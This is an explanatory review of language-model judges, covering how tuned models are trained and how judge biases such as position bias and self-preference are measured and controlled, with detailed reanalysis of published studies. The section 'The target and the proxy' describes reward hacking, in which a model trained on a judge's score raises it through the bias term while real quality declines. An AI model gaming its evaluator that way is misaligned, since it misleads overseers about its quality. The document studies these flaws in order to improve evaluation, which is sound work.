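# Self-preference in language-model judges and mode collapse in tuned models: how each distorts the evaluation of alignment

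## How tuned language models are trained, and how other models grade them

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text written by itself or another language model. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for "large language model". It spread from 2023 onwards because human graders are slow and expensive, and it now supplies the scores on many benchmarks and part of the signal that developers use to train their models. Two problems distort those scores. A judge may favour its own writing, or writing like it, by more than the quality warrants (self-preference bias). The training that makes a model helpful and safe may also concentrate its answers on a few of the many that would be equally good (mode collapse), which a judge that grades answers one at a time cannot detect. Both problems matter for alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as the people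 who build and use it would want, because much of the evidence on this now comes from judges.

### From base model to tuned model

Given any stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it, so for every question the model defines a distribution over all the answers it could give. To produce an answer, software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers. Mode collapse is a property of the distribution, so one answer is almost no evidence of whether it has occurred.

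Perplexity, which is calculated from the same probabilities, measures how surprising a text is to a model. Suppose a phrase has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root, the geometric mean of the probabilities, is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity measures how familiar a text is to the model rather than how good it is, so a cliché scores low and a correct but unusual answer may score high. It also depends on which model is used to calculate it. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because sampling favours tokens to which it gives high probability.

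A base model has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. Lambert (2025) compares a base model with a tuned one in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

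Tuning usually starts with supervised examples, which are prompts paired with good answers. Developers continue the model's next-token training on these examples. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe later developers extended, used about 10,000 of them. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of which came from other language models, including GPT-4o.

Next come preference data. Raters, either people or other models, see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, typically a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number for an answer. The standard version ties the numbers to the choices like this:

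probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either one. If answer A scores one point higher, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. The model learns from raters' choices, so if raters favored long or confident answers, it learns to give those answers higher scores.

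In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this goes wrong in ways that Lambert lists: repeated text, sudden switches of language, readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

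average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the starting model is most often the one that came out of the supervised stage. The penalty is heavy when the tuned model often produces text that the starting model considered improbable. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward. Between them, the reward and the penalty pin down an exact target distribution, a reweighted version of the starting model. The penalty is standard when the reward comes from human preferences, but many developers switch it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

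Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It trains the model directly on the preference pairs to widen the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, measured relative to the starting model.

### Three ways to use a judge

The systematic study of language-model judges began with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Users plainly preferred tuned chat models to the base models they were built from, but scores on exam-style benchmarks hardly differed between the two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues therefore wrote 80 open-ended, two-turn questions (MT-Bench), set up a website where visitors voted between two anonymous chatbots (Chatbot Arena), and tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for the human voters.

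A judge model can choose between two answers or score a single answer, say from 1 to 10. For a choice, the prompt contains the question and both answers, labelled A and B, and asks for a short comparison followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models to rank, since ten models need ten scores per question but form 45 pairs. But Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

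A judge can also grade an answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a scheme in which each criterion has a weight, negative for faults, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by a normalising constant. For example, if a rubric has three merits weighted 5, 3 and 2 and one fault weighted −2, and the constant is the sum of the positive weights, an answer with the first two merits and the fault scores (5 + 3 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. Some rubrics are stricter. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an output normally passes only if the judge, by default Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, answers yes to every check.

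It isn't clear that judges grade better with a rubric than by stating a bare preference, although rubrics look more objective. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a study in which a GPT-5.4 grader matched attorneys' rankings more closely when it compared pairs of answers than when it applied a rubric. It also cites work on US exams in which a pairwise judge given the rubric did about as well as ordinary rubric grading.

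Any of these formats can include a reference answer for the judge, which helps a great deal on questions with a right answer. On a small set of mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

### Win rates and the order of the answers

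A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer. The rate depends on the opponent and the judge, and it can be high even when both models' answers are poor. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, an automatic test in which a GPT-4 judge compared each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline. The baseline was another version of GPT-4, so every comparison included an answer from a model related to the judge.

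A more basic weakness of win rates is that verdicts depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed judges the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Inconsistent verdicts mostly favored the first answer, even though the prompt explicitly told the judges to ignore the order. This was a hard test, since two answers from one model are often about equally good.

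Newer judges also show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave each of four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict on the models, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, and the other two judges fell in between. The bias doesn't always favor the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders on 908 comparisons of summaries. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 conflicts and almost no overall preference for either position.

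Position bias is largest when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is when people most need a careful judge. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders, count a win only when the same answer wins twice, and call everything else a tie. Randomising the order takes less computation and works over large samples. Any test for self-preference needs one of these remedies, because a judge that favours the first position will appear to favour itself if its own answers always come first.

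### How far the first judges agreed with people

Using language models as judges became respectable because their verdicts agreed with those of humans. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties were included, and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were treated as ties, the figures for first-turn answers were 66% and 63%.

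These averages mix easy and hard cases. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, an untuned base model, and those two are easy to tell apart. GPT-4 agreed with the humans nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% of the time on the most equal, where guessing would give 50%.

The same study contains an early discussion of "self-enhancement bias", a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data, and that the differences were too small, to establish a bias. They added that a cleaner experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without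 changing its quality.

### Where judges work now

Benchmarks in specialist fields now routinely rely on language-model judges. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, three legal experts graded a sample of at least a tenth of the questions in each area. *PLawBench* then compared three candidate judges with the experts and chose Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose scores correlated best with theirs. This is good practice, though a high overall correlation does not rule out a judge that is too generous to one model. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, took further precautions. It hid the name of the system that wrote each solution from its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and had five other judges and a group of human graders mark a subset of the same work.

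Judges also supply training rewards. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge marked answers against about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt on average, and the score served as the reward. Judging for fifty training steps cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, and then fell. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small base model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone changed the results substantially.

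Safety work also uses judges. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model selects which of two answers better fits a written principle, and those selections become preference data for training. In automated alignment audits, one model probes another for misconduct and a judge grades the transcripts.

### The target and the proxy

These scores are supposed to track alignment, which is harder to define. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), described alignment as training models to act as the user intends. A fuller standard requires a model to be helpful, honest, safe and responsive to the range of people it serves. The last requirement matters because many questions have several good answers, and a model that always gives the same one may suit some users well and others badly. MT-Bench was never meant to cover all of this. Zheng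 and colleagues wrote that their study emphasised helpfulness and largely neglected safety, and that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score.

A judge's score is therefore a proxy evaluation, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the quality people care about. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the relation as a sum:

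judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Adding questions to the test averages out the noise but not the bias. Training on the score makes the problem worse, because a model can raise its reward through the bias term as easily as through the quality term. Lambert writes that in such training, real quality typically improves with the score for a while, then declines as the score keeps rising.

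The quality term in this sum describes one answer to one prompt. The sum has no term for the range of a model's answers, so even an unbiased judge would not measure mode collapse. Self-preference is part of the bias term, but an evaluator sees only the total. When a judge gives its own answers high marks, the bias may be large, or the answers may be better.

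## Telling bias from a deserved preference for one's own answer

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. If a strong model and a weak one answer the same questions and the strong model judges each pair, accurate verdicts would mostly favor its own answers. The judge's verdicts alone therefore cannot show how much of its self-preference is bias. To measure the bias, researchers must compare those verdicts with reference verdicts on the same pairs, which they treat as correct. Reference verdicts may come from an answer key, human raters (as in the study by Zheng and colleagues) or unrelated models.

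Incompetence can also look like bias. Judges make more mistakes on questions they could not answer themselves, and on those questions a judge's own answer is wrong, so a mistaken vote for it counts as bias. A judge that chose at random on every hard question would pick its own wrong answer half the time, but it would pick another model's wrong answer just as often. The cause determines whether the replacement should be a more capable judge or one unrelated to the models it compares.

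### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

The clearest arithmetic comes from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. The judge compares its own answer with another model's, and they record the probability that it votes for itself. The average over all questions is the self-preference rate. The true win rate is the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is the better one, according to the reference verdict. Then

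bias = self-preference rate − true win rate

This difference splits into two kinds of error:

bias = (1 − true win rate) × (probability of choosing its own answer when that is worse) − true win rate × (probability of rejecting its own answer when that is better)

Suppose a model's answer is better on 70% of questions, and as a judge the model chooses its own answer 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. Its self-preference rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.78, so its bias is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08. The bias is also the difference between unearned credit, the share of questions on which the model chooses its own worse answer (0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15), and unrecognised merit, the share on which it rejects its own better answer (0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07).

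Because the two errors offset each other, a judge can have a bias near zero and still give many wrong verdicts. If this judge chose its own answer only 79% of the time when that answer was better, its bias would nearly vanish, but it would still choose its own answer in half the comparisons it should lose. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on unearned self-preference, the judge's probability of choosing its own answer when that answer is worse, which is 0.50 here.

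The 0.50 still mixes favouritism with incompetence. To separate them, Roytburg and colleagues keep the question and the opposing answer and replace the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from a third model. If the judge chooses the substitute 0.42 of the time, then only 0.08 of the 0.50 is specific to its own answer. (This 0.08 matches the net bias above by coincidence. It applies only to the 30% of questions on which the judge's answer was worse, so over all questions it comes to 0.024.)

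### Questions with an answer key

Early work on self-preference mostly used summaries and conversations, which have no answer key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions testing factual knowledge (MMLU), and Python exercises that a program can test (MBPP+). Their eleven judges came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and saw each pair in both orders.

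Models that did better on the tasks also judged answers more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 in programming. They also chose their own answers more often, usually correctly. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

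The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that always chose its own answer, without reading either one, would be right whenever its answer was better. For a strong model facing weak opponents, that is nearly always. Problems that the judge got wrong and the opponent got right are more informative. On these, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73.5% on MMLU, while the small Llama-3.2-3B did so about a third of the time or less. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, which makes strong models risky judges of the questions they fail.

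The 86% is unreliable, though. It gives seven opponents equal weight, and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer every time against the five weakest. Those five must rarely have solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B failed, so their results probably rest on few cases. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, which solved such problems more often, it chose its own answer 53% and 50% of the time. The experiment also had no control to show whether Qwen2.5-72B would have chosen the same mistakes if another model had made them.

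### Reference verdicts for open-ended questions

Most of what judges grade has no answer key. In place of one, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of three models unrelated to the judges under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It draws 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval (general requests), a German-to-English translation set and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). As in the subtraction above, it takes the win rate that a judge gives itself and subtracts the win rate that the panel gives it.

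Whether a model appears to favour itself can depend on the reference used. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%, so Qwen appears to favour itself by 2.3 points. But the panel gave Qwen 54.5%, and by that standard Qwen had underrated itself by 2.2 points.

The measure can give the same bias different scores, depending on how far apart the two answers are in quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues suppose that a judge sees each answer's true quality but adds a bonus to its own, and they convert the resulting difference into a probability with the logistic curve that reward models use. A bonus of 0.5 raises the judge's probability of choosing its own answer from 50% to 62% if the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% if its own is already three points better. The same bias therefore scores 12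 points in the first case and 2 in the second. A model that deserves to win 90% of comparisons can never score above 10, however biased it is.

This undermines the study's conclusion that larger models are less biased. Compared with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B overrated itself by 2.1 points and Qwen2.5-0.5B by 41.7. But a model with half a billion parameters should lose almost every comparison with one of 70 billion. If it chose at random, it would pick its own answer about 50% of the time, and its measured bias would be over 40 points without any favouritism. The small model did choose almost at random when Roytburg and colleagues reran this pairing with their control. It picked its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time.

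The formula also explains why the two Chen studies seem to disagree about model size. Suppose a small model's answer is worse on 80% of questions, and it chooses its own answer on 50% of those. Suppose a large model's answer is worse on 10% of questions, and it chooses its own answer on 80% of those. The large model has the higher unearned self-preference, 0.80 against 0.50, but the lower unearned credit over all questions, 0.08 against 0.40. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured unearned self-preference, and the measure in *Beyond the Surface* is closer to unearned credit.

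### Substituting another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to four earlier experiments: the two Chen studies, a reading-comprehension experiment, and the summarisation tests in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked self-preference to self-recognition. For each question where a judge's own answer had lost to an opponent's, they looked for other models' answers that had lost to the same opponent on the same question. The judge then compared each of these answers with the opponent's, in both orders, and they averaged the results if they had found several. They evaluated 37,448 queries across 16 models, most released in 2024 or earlier.

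The table gives some of the results from Roytburg and colleagues. The third column is the difference between the other two. "CNN" refers to summaries of CNN news articles.

| Judge and task | Chose its own losing answer | Chose another model's losing answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
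| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TruthfulQA | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The control removes most of the raw rate in every row, but the remainder is substantial for some large models. The control also changes which judges look biased. In programming, Gemma-2-27B chose its own losing answers 41.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. After the control, Qwen's rate is higher, at 10.3 points to Gemma's 8.4.

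The results also vary by task. In mathematics, the excess falls below zero for seven of the eleven judges, and only two still show a statistically significant excess. On MMLU, seven of the eleven still do, which surprised Roytburg and colleagues because multiple-choice questions have a right answer. They suspect that tuning leads models to favor certain persuasive styles, which then show up in their answers. All six results for translation and truthfulness also stay significant. This matters for alignment because judges are most useful on open-ended tasks like these.

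### What the 89.6% figure measures

The main figure from this work is 89.6%, but the work describes it inconsistently. According to the preprint's abstract, the control "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". In the body, the figure is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty accounts for. The conference abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* states something close to the reverse, that the findings that survive the control cover 89.6% of the "total self-preference probability mass". In the lay summary on the same page, the figure is the share of reported instances that show no sign of true self-preference.

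The full table of results lists the percentage by which the control lowers the raw rate for each judge and task. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the rate falls from 62.0 to 19.3, a drop of 69%. The unweighted average of these percentages is 89.6% without the four results on news summaries and 93.5% with them. Each percentage equals the substitute rate divided by the own-answer rate, so judges chose another model's losing answer, on average, about 90% as often as they chose their own. This average is not a share of instances, and it doesn't mean that nine in ten judges are unbiased.

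Even on that reading, the average needs care because percentages above 100 pull it up. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.2-3B chose its own losing answers 18.7% of the time and other models' 31.3% of the time, which enters the average as a fall of 167%. The average also gives a result based on 20 questions the same weight as one based on more than 2,000. The average judge on MMLU chose its own losing answer 49.1% of the time, and 6.9 percentage points of that remained after the control.

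Another much-quoted finding is that only about half of the earlier results stay significant (28 of 54 in the table). But a result can lose significance because the sample is small. For example, Qwen2.5-7B keeps an excess of 9.4 points in mathematics, which narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.051) on 29 problems.

Some numbers in the text also differ from those in the table. Llama-3.1-8B falls from 49% to 3.2% on AlpacaEval in the text, but from 39.1% to 6.8% in the table. The table is safer to rely on, since the appendix gives raw rates between 38.8% and 41.5% for that judge against each of its four opponents. In mathematics, five judges are at or below zero in the text, but seven are in the table.

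### Is a matched wrong answer equally bad?

The matching guarantees only that both answers lost to the same opponent, so one could be a near miss and the other nonsense. If a strong judge's losing answers tend to be the near misses, choosing them more often than the substitutes is justified, but the control would wrongly count that as bias.

Roytburg and colleagues reply that a judge's overall win rate correlates closely (0.85) with the average win rate of its substitutes, so the substitutes are not generally much stronger or weaker than the judge. The results did not shift when they used more substitutes per question or left out models from the judge's own developer. Including those models could have hidden self-preference, because family bias would raise the substitute rate.

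On questions with a right answer, a judge that wrongly believes the answer is B will tend to favour any response that argues for B. Its own response nearly always does, while a substitute may argue for C, so the excess could come from the mistaken belief rather than from a preference for its own response. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, MMLU and programming, the excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the mistaken belief does not explain all of the excess.

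Roytburg and colleagues also tried using only the two models closest to each judge in overall accuracy as substitutes. The excess was 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B, and only the Qwen model stayed more than two standard errors above zero. They call the three methods consistent and report that two judges changed sign, but their table shows four of the eleven changing sign under one method or the other, all with values within seven points of zero. The general pattern holds, with little or no excess for small judges and a real one for at least some large ones, but the size of a particular judge's excess depends heavily on how one picks the substitutes.

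GPT-4's −17.8 on news summaries probably reflects a poor match between its summaries and their substitutes more than a bias against its own work. The substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, whose losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's. GPT-4 also chose those supposedly worse summaries 67% of the time. A judge that was guessing would choose them about 50% of the time, so GPT-4 seems to have disagreed with the reference, GPT-5.2, about what makes a summary good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the bias on answers of equal quality, so it needs no losing answers.

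Roytburg and colleagues offer another argument that uncertainty explains most of the raw rate. They calculated the entropy of each vote, which is 1 when a judge is split evenly between two answers and 0 when it is certain. On questions that a judge had failed, the entropy was about the same whether it was judging its own answer or a substitute from another model. This doesn't rule out bias, because a judge that is 70% in favour of its own answer has the same entropy as one that is 70% against the substitute. Authorship could therefore reverse the verdict without changing the entropy.

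### Other models' verdicts as the standard

Without an answer key, telling bias from a deserved preference depends on how reliable the reference panel is. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their panel with human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval prompts, each answered by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter one. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and the humans gave it 63%. They agreed on 74% of individual prompts, which is modest because always choosing the larger model would have matched the humans on 63%.

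The panel is better at estimating overall win rates, where its errors partly cancel out, than at deciding which answer to a given prompt is worse. Measuring unearned self-preference depends on these per-prompt verdicts. Whenever the panel wrongly marks the judge's own answer as worse, the judge's correct vote for that answer counts as unearned.

Roytburg and colleagues reused this panel so that their reproduction would match the original. Its three members agreed moderately well, at 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could still share errors, since models trained in similar ways may have the same preferences. Roytburg and colleagues accept that the panel may carry biases unrelated to authorship and recommend human labels for future work. Their control gives some protection, because any error that affects the judge's answers and the substitutes equally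 cancels in the subtraction. But if the panel undervalues a merit that the judge's answers have and the substitutes lack, the error remains, and a judge that recognises the merit will look biased.

A panel's errors can also favour the judge. For a medical benchmark, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used as their standard the majority verdict of five models, one from each family they were testing. They point out that this understates the bias because each family's preferences help set the standard.

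### Harsh and lenient judges

The studies above asked judges to choose between two answers. When judges give scores instead, bias is harder to measure because some mark more generously than others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a GPT judge called Terra rated its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. Yet when the study compared the points that different judges gave to the same answer, Terra had the most negative own-answer bias of any judge, −0.75 on a scale from 0 to 5. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answer few points and the other answers even fewer. The study therefore relies on ranks, testing whether a judge places its own answer higher in the same list than the other judges do. By that measure every judge favoured itself, including the Qwen judges, whose answers were the weakest in the panel and almost never won.

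Pombal and colleagues account for leniency by taking the rate at which a judge passes its own answers on criteria they fail, and dividing it by the judge's average rate for answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The rates from the worked example, 0.50 and 0.42, give a ratio of about 1.2. Ratios can make small differences between rare errors look large, since 2% against 1% gives a ratio of 2 for a difference of one percentage point. They are still useful for a lenient judge, because leniency raises both rates. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persisted when they controlled for item difficulty and judge quality.

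*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimated leniency and quality together, using ten recent models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove differences in writing style, each model picked 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements instead of writing anything, and did so 30 times. All ten models scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher marks on average. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while one Qwen model marked its own selections 0.90 lower.

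These gaps turned out to say little about bias. Nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high marks, not just Kimi. Chae and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each score is a sum:

score = baseline + bonus for the judge's own selection + leniency of the judge + quality of the selecting model + effect of the particular selection + noise

The bonus was 0.18 points with all ten judges included. Two of them barely distinguished between selections, giving at least 81% of their marks to two neighbouring scores. Without those two, the bonus was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Excluding judges after seeing the results can bias the result, but Chae and colleagues also refitted the model to all ten judges with a separate bonus for each, and again found no significant average effect.

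So quality and leniency can produce a large raw gap on their own, even among current models. The experiment cannot show that judges of prose are unbiased, because it gave judges no differences in style to favour. The bonus also varied considerably between judges, and an average near zero is compatible with some judges favouring their own answers and others marking their own down.

### Judges that reason before they decide

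If poor judgment causes most unearned self-preference, letting a judge reason before its verdict should reduce it, and in experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues it did. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 71% of mathematics cases when it had to give a verdict at once, and in 56% when it reasoned step by step first. A version of the model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length did so in 35%. In programming, the three figures were 50%, 30% and 5%. The reductions on MMLU were often smaller, and the figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 73%, 69% and 62%. The last figure in each series comes from a different model judging its own, different answers, so only the first drop isolates the effect of reasoning.

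Those are raw rates, and a fall in them may mean only that the judge has become more accurate. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step condition with their control for five judges on the three tasks. The excess specific to the judge's own answers was lower than in their main results in 11 of the 15 cases and higher in 4. Three of the rises were in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The comparison is rough, because that judge's main result is based on 28 problems and its step-by-step result on 122.

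Roytburg and colleagues write that there is limited evidence that reasoning helps and that self-preference rose on MMLU. Their tables show that the raw rate rose there for four of the five judges, but the controlled excess fell for all five. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. On that task, reasoning seems to have made judges somewhat fairer to other models' answers without making them less likely to be misled by wrong ones.

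Models built for reasoning are not reliably less biased either. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models that share the same base model. Measured against their panel, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B overrated itself by 2.6 points, the reasoning model QwQ-32B by 0.6, and a second reasoning model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, by 4.8. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce judges' self-preference on IFEval, which tests simple instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas.

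## How large the bias is, and for which models and tasks

When Yang and colleagues had 20 models judge pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Those that favoured their own include two of Google's Gemma 3 models and the newest DeepSeek model in the test, while those that favoured other models' answers include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Llama models. Some of these judges showed the opposite bias in studies that used other tasks and grading methods.

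### Pairs of equally good answers

All 20 models answered the same 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote no answers themselves, marked each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the average of their marks served as its quality. Yang and colleagues treated two answers to a prompt as equal if these averages lay within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with the equal answers of other models, over 1,000 pairs per judge, and saw every pair in both orders. The measure is

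bias = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders − baseline

The baseline uses equal pairs in which other models wrote both answers, one of which is the target. It is the share of these pairs in which the judge chose the target in both orders.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Its bias is therefore 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307 (95% interval 0.259 to 0.350), the highest of the 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229 (95% interval −0.270 to −0.183). Both intervals exclude zero, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either result.

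The baseline of 0.43 is below 0.5 because judges sometimes change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. Each third-party pair is counted twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge chooses one of the two targets if it gives the same verdict in both orders, and neither if its verdict changes. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. That share was about 87% for LongCat and 84% for Claude. If they were equally consistent when one of the answers was their own, LongCat chose its own answer in about 85% of the comparisons where its verdict was the same in both orders, and Claude in about 23%.

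The subtraction corrects for indecision, but it can't remove a general taste that the judge's own writing satisfies, such as a liking for long answers or a certain style. Yang and colleagues intend it to remove these tastes too. Suppose a judge always prefers the answer with a bulleted list and always writes one, while other models rarely do. It would choose its own answer nearly every time. Because the baseline can never exceed 0.5, the measured bias would be about 0.5 or more, even though the judge would have chosen any other model's bulleted answer just as readily. LongCat would gain the same places on a leaderboard whether its bias came from such a taste or from favoring its own answers because they are its own. But the source matters a great deal to anyone who wants to remove the bias, since hiding the author's name would not stop a judge from preferring bulleted lists.

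The paired answers are also less equal in quality than their label implies. GPT-5-Chat's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap that counted as a tie. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to separate, into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That agreement is decent for borderline cases, but some of LongCat's apparent favouritism could be a correct preference for answers that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini slightly underrated.

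A judge can also look neutral because it can't tell good answers from bad. To check for this, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. Thirteen of the 20 models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between, so weak judgement alone doesn't explain why some models favour themselves and some favour others.

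Some of the failures on this check are hard to believe. GLM-4.5-Air gave consistent verdicts on about 83% of third-party pairs, yet it chose the better of two very unequal answers only 52% of the time. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 55% and 51%. The prompt for the bias comparisons asked for only a single letter, and if the check used the same format, it may have suited reasoning models badly. Kimi K2 Thinking changed its verdict with the order so often that its baseline was only 0.108. Its bias therefore could not have fallen below −0.108, and the measured value was −0.102.

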